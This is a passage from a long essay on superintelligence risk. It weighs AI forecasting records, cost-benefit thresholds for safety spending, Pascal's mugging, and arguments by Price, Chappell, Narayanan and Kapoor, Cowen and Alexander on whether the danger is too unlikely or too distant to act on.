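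Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing will change. This supports the habit behind the default view, which Scott Alexander compared to a rock with a message written on it. But a second rule, that current trends will continue, also beat the individuals. The two rules produce the same forecast for a war that has not started, but different forecasts for a benchmark with rising scores. On AI, following the trend was more accurate.

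### Why a miss on mathematics bears only partly on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about any long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. These results therefore don't show that people who were too cautious about the olympiad are also too relaxed about extinction.

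A survey after the tournament helps to explain this. The 78 superforecasters who answered it had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. Hadshar reports that when they had to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, their median rose to 1%. The same assumption took the AI experts from 2% to 6%. (AGI here meant AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or would change the world about as much.)

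If recent progress persuaded every superforecaster that AGI will exist by 2070, their estimate would more than quadruple, but it would still be only a sixth of the experts' estimate on the same assumption. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what would happen after AGI arrives. A gold medal in mathematics is not evidence on any of the points the doubters made in their written reasons: that killing people in remote places would be very hard, that a machine would have little reason to do it, and that people would not hand over critical systems.

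Neither group has a record of forecasting over such long periods. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) cites *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts, which found that forecasts were less accurate the further away an event was. Tetlock had no data on whether forecasting more than three to five years ahead is futile. He collected a few forecasts over longer periods, but some of those will not come due until 2097.

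### What the experts of 2026 expect

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

These dates use a demanding definition of AGI. A system must be on the market, cost no more than five times as much as a person, and outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the median was 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this happens.

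Multiplying the two answers gives rough unconditional probabilities. Experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039 if it comes this century, which makes 20% overall. The overall probability is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% in about 2057. The question is also about what the panel will *agree* on, which could lag behind the facts. The Forecasting Research Institute has already had to correct a result from this kind of question, in *Introducing LEAP*, after a reader showed that it had confused a prediction of other people's answers with the probability of the event.

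The panel has already underestimated near-term AI progress. Late in 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

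The set had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks rests on a few problems. The 14% forecast amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader added that earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one.

### How the larger surveys moved

AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers, asking them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

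- In 2016, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2061, a result that Toby Ord cites in Nautilus.
- In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers answered, and the date was about 2060.
- In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered, and the date was 2047.

The estimate hardly changed for six years, then dropped by about thirteen years in little more than one year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the last two surveys. The 2023 answers are now three years old, and they predate the olympiad result and AI systems that can do long programming tasks by themselves.

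Forecasts depend on the wording of the question as much as on the news. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance only by 2116, compared with 2047 for every *task*. An occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they are 69 years apart. Anyone who cites 2047 against the default view, or 2116 for it, is relying on one of two inconsistent answers.

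### Forecasts against measurements

Many forecasters now use a measure from METR called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds how long the tasks can get before a model's success rate falls to a given level. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour, its 80% time horizon is one hour.

In April 2026, when this horizon was an hour and a half, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long it would be at the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Less than three weeks later, on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth expected over eight months had already happened.

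The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. The forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December 2026 means one doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027, so experts who expected to wait until 2030 must have thought that progress would slow sharply.

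A three-hour horizon does not mean that the model can replace an engineer for three hours. The tasks used to measure horizons are self-contained and have a clear test of success, unlike most of a programmer's work. The horizon also depends heavily on the chosen success rate, since the same Mythos preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR gives only a lower bound because it has too few long tasks and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

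Models have also come close to the maximum score on ordinary benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to medicine. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 answered 44% of them correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) says that models now score above 90%, so MMLU no longer distinguishes between the best ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems from 2021, the best model initially solved about 7%, while a computer science doctoral student who did not much like mathematics solved 40%. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 solved about 95% of a sample of 500 problems.

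Both benchmarks thus went from hard to nearly useless in about four years. But models that score high on exams still fail in odd ways on other tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people.

### Where the enthusiasts were wrong

People who expect superintelligence soon also have a forecasting record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly.

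| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
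| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

(OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, around the time of the survey, and it raised the starting score to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified.)

This is a much better record on AI than that of the tournament's superforecasters, although forecasting one year ahead is easier. The one-year forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but flaws in the benchmark may partly explain this. OpenAI later audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59% of those, or about 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A score of 81% may therefore have been close to the highest a model could legitimately get. The forecasters were more clearly wrong about public concern, which they expected to grow about fivefold but which hardly changed.

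*AI 2027*'s authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and judged that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as described. At that pace, the events it set between the start of 2025 and the end of 2027 would take four and a half years instead of three, and its climax would come in mid-2029. They had moved their own forecasts later during 2025, but *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that they have since moved them slightly earlier again.

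Something similar happened on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Hadshar records that its median date for "weakly general AI" was 2028 in October 2022. It fell to about 2026 after the release of GPT-4, but by July 2026 it was back at August 2028. The definition probably explains part of this, because it requires one system to pass several tests, including learning the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and AI companies have little reason to train a chatbot on that. The median for a more demanding kind of general AI fell from 2040 to 2032 over the same period.

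Firms have also been slower to use AI than one would expect from its test scores. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict. That fits the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor cite that people use generative AI for a small share of their working hours.

Reliability is one likely reason. Stanford HAI reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, fail in about one in three attempts on structured benchmarks. An agent that succeeds at each task two times in three would complete a job of five such tasks only 13% of the time. The revenue figures are evidence against Patel, though. With an outdated starting value corrected, the three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even the enthusiasts had expected.

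### Which version of the default view do the errors hurt?

The errors in forecasting AI capability are the strongest evidence in this record against the claim that superintelligence is too distant to matter. They do not refute it, because no benchmark measures superintelligence and the panel's AGI would still fall short of Bostrom's definition. But the forecasters mostly underestimated progress, so someone who relied on their dates should now move them earlier. A delay of a year and a half from the timeline in *AI 2027* gives the claim little support, because it hardly matters to someone who thought superintelligence was a century away.

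The olympiad is the most troubling case for the claim that it is too early to act. Good forecasters still thought a gold medal very unlikely less than three years before it happened. Anyone who waited for them to call it likely before preparing would have started too late. Slow adoption supports the claim, because it gives ministries and employers more time to adjust. It is less reassuring about dangers that could arise inside an AI company, which can use its own systems without waiting for customers to adopt them.

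None of these results shows whether attention has better uses. Like the donor Anna, someone can raise their estimate of the chance of superintelligence and still give to a health charity. The nearest thing to evidence comes from asking the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among catastrophic risks, with no option to give to health charities. Hadshar reports that both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to AI. When the superforecasters had to divide $50 billion among the same risks in a world that spent nothing on any of them, they ended up putting nuclear war first. They seem to have thought that AI deserved less money than nuclear war in total, but that it was getting too little at the time.

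## How unlikely must superintelligence be before it can be ignored?

A risk can be too small to bother with, but how small depends on what a precaution costs and how much it helps. On average, a precaution pays for itself when the probability of the disaster, *p*, meets this condition:

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

Here *C* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the loss at stake, and *r* is the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. Suppose a $50 smoke alarm would halve the chance that a fire destroys a $100,000 house. It is worth buying if that chance is above 1 in 1,000 over the life of the alarm. (The earlier rule for false alarms and misses gives the same answer, with *C* as the cost of a false alarm and *rL* − *C* as the extra cost of a miss.)

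Now suppose governments could spend $1 billion on making superintelligence safer. Suppose also that the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive and that the governments value each life at $1 million, so *L* is $8 quadrillion. If the money removes 0.1% of the risk, it is worth spending when the risk is above 1 in 8,000. If it removes only one millionth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1 in 8.

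These thresholds are for the probability of the catastrophe, and the thresholds for the arrival of superintelligence are higher. If superintelligence had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the first threshold would be a 1 in 800 chance that it arrives. In the second case, even certain arrival would not justify the spending. A defender of the default view can therefore accept that the danger is real and large and still decline to spend the billion, because they think it would do too little good.

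The same formula gives the value of *r* that someone with a particular estimate of the risk would need.

| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk that $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | More than all of it |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 8,000 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in the 2022 tournament) | About 1 part in 30,000 |
| 3% (AI experts in the same tournament) | 1 part in 240,000 |

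The superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 differed by a factor of about eight. The two values of *r* above differ by a factor of a thousand, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. For people whose estimates fall in the lower three rows, the usefulness of the work probably matters more than the exact probability.

A donor can pass the test and still have a better use for the money. The donor Anna, who puts the risk at 3%, passes easily if a life is worth $1 million, because her threshold is then 0.125%. If she values a life at $5,000, which is what it would cost her health charity to save one, the threshold rises to 25% and she fails.

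Economists have run versions of the test for whole countries. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value US policymakers place on a life, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

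The 5% is what removing the whole risk would be worth. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, no more than about 0.5% of GDP a year would be justified. Jones says the right amount depends on how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 30% a year. With moderate aversion to risk, the planner would go ahead only if the chance of immediate extinction was below 0.28%, so even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be too high. The paper also finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun estimates. It concludes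 that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". That conclusion is too strong, because the 10% is what society should give up for a guaranteed good outcome, and no spending on AI safety can currently guarantee one.

### Price's low bar

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that people who dismiss the danger forget a basic rule of safety. The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price (2023) offers his title, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for the rule and hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today.

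His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals warned that the seals might fail in the cold. After a NASA official said he was appalled by this advice, the engineers' managers overruled them. All seven crew members died. NASA's managers told the inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. The engineers were much closer, since NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions.

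Price suggests a standard from commercial aviation for AI that might threaten the whole species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He calls this a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

How much risk an AI company may impose on everyone is a different question from how much other people should spend on reducing it. At $1 million per life, a 1 in 10 million chance of all 8 billion people dying is an expected loss of $800 million. That is more than enough to justify an investigation, but not a $1 billion programme, even one that would remove the whole risk. The probability needed to justify investigating a danger can therefore be much lower than the probability needed to justify expensive action.

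Price also argues that the rule puts the burden of proof on those who would ignore the danger. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The comparison works well for checks that take little time or effort. A hospital can test everybody who comes in with chest pain, but it would not operate on all of them.

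Price also advises listening to experts, especially when their message is unwelcome. That was easier with *Challenger*, where the people giving the warning had designed the system in question. Nobody has yet designed a superintelligence, and Price admits that there are major figures on both sides. His argument is stronger when he says that the editors of *Nature* could not have been certain enough to dismiss the worried experts.

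### Chappell's minimal argument

Price says how low the bar should be, but not why the danger from superintelligence clears it. The philosopher Richard Chappell tries to show that with as few assumptions as possible. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, addresses people who think the subject is not worth discussing at all. His argument has four premises:

1. Humanity will build superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. A reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it comes within five years.
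2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long.
3. Even without any sudden jump in what AI can do, people might gradually lose control of their future.
4. We should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of losing control. A 1% chance of building, within a decade, a technology that we might not survive counts as a credible risk.

He concludes that the risk from AI calls for urgent investigation and precautions, and asks anyone who disagrees to say which premise they reject.

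A commenter, the AI researcher fergusq, rejected the first. Fergusq argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1% unless there is evidence to raise it, and that progress in language models is not such evidence because these models cannot work out which abilities they lack and then efficiently learn them. Fergusq also pointed to Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned computer might do. Computing seemed to be advancing quickly then too, but the first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later.

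Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade when AI has just surprised nearly everyone, and when some experts think superintelligence may be close, than in a decade picked at random. Lovelace could have been 99% sure that progress would soon hit an obstacle and still have allowed a 1% chance that it would not. Another commenter, David Mathers, started from a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Dividing that by five to allow for doubts about the next decade still leaves 0.5%, though he said that his 25% might be much too high.

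Yarrow Bouchard objected that nobody can test such small probabilities. Someone who gives superintelligence a 2% chance in the next decade and someone who gives it 0.002% both expect the decade to pass without it. If superintelligence doesn't arrive, a person who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now give the first a 49.5% chance of being right and the second 50.5%. Experience will hardly ever settle this kind of dispute, as Bouchard says, but the difficulty applies equally to both estimates, so it gives no reason to prefer the smaller one.

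The commenters also argued about whose opinion should count. Fergusq saw no reason to defer to clever people who offer no evidence, and thought AI companies had strong financial motives to say their goal was near. Mathers replied that anyone can misjudge an argument, so it makes sense to shift one's view somewhat towards that of informed people who disagree. Bouchard answered that intelligent people also believe in alien visitors. Mathers thought that was different, because superintelligence would break no known law of physics and large companies were already trying to build something like it. Those reasons distinguish superintelligence from alien visitors, but they don't establish that its probability is 1%.

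Fergusq's other objection is harder to answer because it applies even if the 1% is correct. Fergusq said that plenty of people already work on AI safety, and that they can achieve little because nobody can study a technology that does not exist. This would make *r* in the formula close to zero. Chappell admitted that he did not know enough about safety research to comment.

His argument needs a premise about how much of the risk precautions would remove. Suppose there is a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes the overall risk 0.1%. A $1 billion programme that removed a thousandth of that risk would pass the test, because 0.1% is eight times the lowest risk at which it would pass. If the programme removed only a millionth, the risk would have to be 125 times higher, or 12.5%, for it to pass. Investigation is easier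 to justify than the precautions in his conclusion, because it can be cheap and may show whether anything else would help.

Vasco Grilo gave the lowest number. His guess for the risk of human extinction from any cause over the next ten years was 1 in 10 million, the same as the level in Price's aviation comparison. He knew of no quantitative modelling that suggested a higher figure. Even so, he supported some investigation and precautions, and objected only to calling them urgent.

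### When the reassuring argument is wrong

If someone calculates that a risk is 1 in 10 million, the calculation itself might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for very small risks. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is

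P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that the risk is 1% if it does. The second part of the sum is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The first part is about one in a billion, which hardly affects the total. The true risk is ten thousand times higher than the report says, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. (In their own example, Ord and colleagues suppose that the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument failed, which gives a total of just over one in a million.)

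A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and a paper can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Many of those were only slips in rounding or copying, so they are weak evidence of how often a whole argument fails.

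Ord and colleagues judge how reliable an argument is by dividing it into theory, model and calculation. For example, astronomers who estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth rely on a theory of gravity, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and then do the calculation. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being good enough, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9%, there is about a 1.2% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument.

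When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, allowing for error nearly always raises the figure, because there is almost no room for the truth to be lower. This differs from most estimates, where a mistake could just as easily have made the risk look too high. The same reasoning applies to extreme predictions of doom. If an argument makes catastrophe 99.9% certain, a small chance that the argument is wrong should lower the figure.

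Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could ever be small enough to ignore. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. Even physicists' reassurances about CERN's collider could be mistaken, though Häggström held them up as the kind of case that sceptics about superintelligence had not made. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

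For superintelligence, this point matters mainly for estimates as low as Grilo's. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the total risk is about 1 in 100,000, a hundred times his estimate. He could answer that the risk would still be tiny even if his reasoning were wrong, and the two sides would then be arguing about their priors again. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would rise only to about 0.5% if there were a 5% chance that they are wrong and a 3% risk in that case.

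### Pascal's mugging

If small probabilities of enormous losses deserve attention, a person with a wild enough story could demand anything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it "Pascal's mugging". Bostrom later made it into a short dialogue, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal is almost certain that he is lying. But if Pascal thinks the promise has one chance in 100 quadrillion of being kept, and the wallet holds $100, then on a simple expected-value calculation he should hand it over for any promise worth more than $10 quintillion.

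Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about his low bar, but thinks it irrelevant to AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. Chappell thinks that whenever the mugger doubles the offer, Pascal should at least halve the probability of receiving it, so the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. He finds the astronomical stakes in preventing extinction much more credible than the mugger's promise, but offers this as his own judgement and does not argue for it.

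Counting only people alive today also limits how much spending the calculation can justify. With *L* at $8 quadrillion, removing a one in a trillion risk altogether is worth $8,000, and no story about extinction can raise that figure. The limit disappears if *L* includes everyone who might ever live. Bostrom estimates in *Superintelligence* that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ lives. At $1 million each, a $1 billion programme that removed a millionth of the risk would be worthwhile if the risk was above one in 10⁴⁹. Almost any story about extinction would then justify almost any expense, and the sceptic's complaint is fair. But the case for acting on a risk of 0.1% or 3% does not depend on counting future lives.

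A more direct response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some cutoff. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that every decision has such a cutoff, and that a rational person may leave out any outcome less likely than that. He compared this to engineering, where nobody has to measure a beam with infinite precision. Bradley Monton defended a similar rule in 2019. He thought people could reasonably choose different cutoffs, and put his own at about one in two quadrillion.

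Monton's rule lets Pascal keep his wallet, but it doesn't justify ignoring superintelligence. Even Grilo's risk of 1 in 10 million is 200 million times higher than Monton's cutoff. A cutoff of one in a million would exclude Grilo's risk, but a driver who applied it trip by trip would never wear a seat belt, because the chance of dying on most car journeys is lower than that. A 1% risk of extinction over a century is about 1 in 3.7 million per day, so people who applied the cutoff one day at a time could ignore that too.

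The result also depends on how many people decide together. The chance that Anna's $10 million prevents a catastrophe is one millionth of 3%, or 3 in 100 million, so with a cutoff of one in a million, she would treat it as zero. If a thousand donors like her pooled their money and each gift helped as much as hers, the chance would be 3 in 100,000, so with the same cutoff, they would take it seriously.

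A cutoff can even make someone indifferent between two plans that are identical except that one adds a one in two million chance of killing everyone. A defender of cutoffs can fix this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties, but that doesn't solve the other problems.

Expected-value reasoning has its own problems, however, and the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard it is for any theory to avoid trouble. Suppose you are sure of getting something good, and someone offers to make it ten times better in exchange for reducing your chance of getting it by a thousandth. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. But after about 13,800 trades, you have less than a one in a million chance of getting anything. To avoid this, you have to either refuse a trade that offers a huge gain for a tiny reduction in your chance, or say that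 each trade is an improvement on the one before but the last is no improvement on the first. All three options, including accepting every trade, are unattractive, so Pascal's mugging is a problem for everyone's decision theory, including the sceptic's.

### Estimates without a basis

The argument so far depends on having a usable estimate of the risk's probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that no such estimate exists. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases to count and no established theory from which to calculate its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as guesses that look more precise than they are. They point out that if someone announced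 an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years, people would ask for evidence rather than simply accept the number. They also think a government owes its citizens a better justification than such guesses before it restricts what they may do.

We can't tell from even a good forecasting record whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate for AI. The usual scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and a forecaster says 1%, the penalty is almost always 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. It would take a very large number of such questions to expose the mistake.

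Price replies that the difference between AI and *Challenger* is one of degree. The engineers also lacked large statistical trials, and people who manage risks often have to work with rough, disputed expert estimates. Refusing to estimate does not avoid the choice, because doing nothing is one of the options. But the difference of degree is large. The engineers could inspect seals from earlier flights and knew how cold affected them, whereas there is no failed superintelligence to inspect.

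Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is a strong objection to justifying harsh measures with a precise figure. But it applies equally to low figures, so it can't support the claim that superintelligence is too unlikely to matter, and they don't use it that way. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. For example, spending $1 billion to remove a thousandth of the risk passes the test for every estimate above 1 in 8,000. If the same reduction cost $1 trillion, the risk would have to be above 12.5%. People who disagree about the probability could therefore agree on the first expense even if they disagree on the second.

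Legal writers have had a similar argument about regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain, while there is no consensus that the risks exist. But a lack of consensus does not make the probability low. If half the experts put a risk at 5% and the rest at zero, the average estimate is 2.5%. The paper also notes that Cass Sunstein, a well-known defender of cost-benefit analysis, does not insist on it for catastrophic risks and instead asks regulators to choose the cheapest way of achieving their aim. This does not require a probability, but someone still has to decide that the aim is worth pursuing.

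*X-Risk Agnosticism*, an earlier essay by Chappell, offers a way to act on several rough estimates at once. He does not know whether to trust humanity's long record of survival, the experts who are worried, or his own view of the arguments, so he gives each some weight. Suppose someone puts 90% of their trust in a model on which catastrophe this century is practically impossible, and 10% in one that puts the chance at 10%. The overall chance is then about 1%, and it cannot fall below that however low the first model's estimate is.

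Chappell considers any probability from 0.1% to 5% reasonable for all existential risks together, though he calls these "basically made-up numbers". He would ignore the danger only if someone could show that its probability was below perhaps one in a million. He also rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on it. The method is weakest in the choice of models, because anyone can invent a frightening one, and if each gets 10% of our trust, ten of them would use up all of it. A model therefore needs some support before it gets any noticeable weight, so the method still requires evidence, though less of it.

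### Does not knowing favour the sceptic?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) recommends responding to forecasts of doom with "radical agnosticism". He observes that nobody at the start of printing or the age of fossil fuels foresaw what they would lead to. He thinks AI is just as hard to predict, so he considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusts long chains of argument about the danger, because he thinks people become more pessimistic the longer they argue. Destroying something is easier than creating it, and a story about destruction is easier to tell than one about how a complicated society will adapt.

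Scott Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) is a response to Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution (MR). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagines that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. People would have no idea what it was going to do, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

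Alexander considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work. One is that disasters that kill everyone may be so rare that only strong evidence should make us expect one. But neither the starship nor superintelligence has an obvious base rate. No major invention has wiped out humanity, but he says that every time a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, the earlier one died out. Choosing between such reference classes needs its own argument, as it did with the arrival of AI.

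Alexander argues that extinction can't be given a chance of about 1% just because it is one of a hundred possible futures, since the number of futures depends on how finely someone divides them. The aliens in his example might want to study us, trade with us, or give us gingerbread for religious reasons, but inventing more motives does not make an attack less likely.

Alexander argues against treating the chance of superintelligence as zero until someone proves otherwise. He compares this to early 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading between people but some doctors said there was no evidence that it could. When asked for evidence that it couldn't, they said they needed none, because that was the null hypothesis.

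These replies show that ignorance does not make a risk small, but they don't establish that the risk is large. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and says that someone with no information about a claim should give it 50%. That rule has the same problem as even odds about the date of superintelligence, because the answer depends on how the possibilities are divided. The starship example also overstates the case, since the astronomers have already seen the ship, while Narayanan and Kapoor's aliens exist only in a forecast. Superintelligence falls between the two, because nobody has seen one but companies are openly trying to build it.

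Alexander is also a little unfair to Cowen, who concludes that we should go ahead with AI, not that we should forget the danger. Cowen supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it. He argues that the stable world people want to protect is ending anyway, so halting AI would mean facing radical change without its benefits. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, which describes an interview that May, Cowen (2023) adds that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give power to the state. This is a case against burdensome restrictions, but not against precautions that impose little burden.

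His warning about frightening stories is also reasonable, because someone who has spent years thinking up ways for AI to kill people may well overestimate how likely they are. But correcting for that bias means lowering the estimate, say from 10% to 2%, and a 2% risk would still justify the $1 billion programme if the programme removed more than about 1/160,000 of that risk.

Agnosticism also pushes people in different directions, depending on their starting view. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* noted that if people really were radically uncertain, the optimists would become more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. Someone who was 90% sure of doom should lower their estimate a lot, while someone who had put the risk at one in a million should raise theirs.

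## Can preparation wait until superintelligence is near?

Someone can accept that superintelligence is likely and dangerous and still think it is too early to act. They only have to believe that people will be able to prepare much better later, and that there will still be time to do it. Waiting works only if a warning comes that is clear enough to act on and early enough to leave time to prepare.

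### Watching for milestones

The US government took this position in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report expected general AI to be at least decades away, and said that concern about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It recommended tackling the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

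This argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability, but it works only if the best policy is the same whether or not superintelligence arrives. Fixing insecure software is a no-regret policy, worth having in either case. That is less true of research on controlling machines more intelligent than their makers, and not true at all of slowing AI down, which makes sense only if the fears are justified. The exceptions allowed by the word "almost" therefore include most of the measures that people disagree about.

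The officials also wanted the government to keep watch. They had asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching, and got three kinds of answer:

- AI systems would succeed at broader and less structured tasks. For example, a robot might do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person.
- A single method would do work that had previously needed several.
- Researchers would solve particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to learn another faster. A system trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

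They recommended that a federal committee track such milestones and that companies tell the government when one was near. They also warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make this harder.

Ten years later, a single language model can translate between dozens of languages, write Russian poetry and program a computer, so AI has largely passed the milestones on unified methods and transfer learning. But no robot cleans a whole house as well as a person. It is hard to conclude much from this, because the researchers had not said how long general AI would take after each milestone, and the officials had not said what the government should do when AI reached one. The officials did mention in a footnote that a review of fifty years of technology forecasts found that those more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, which is a good reason not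 to rely on the forecast of "at least decades".

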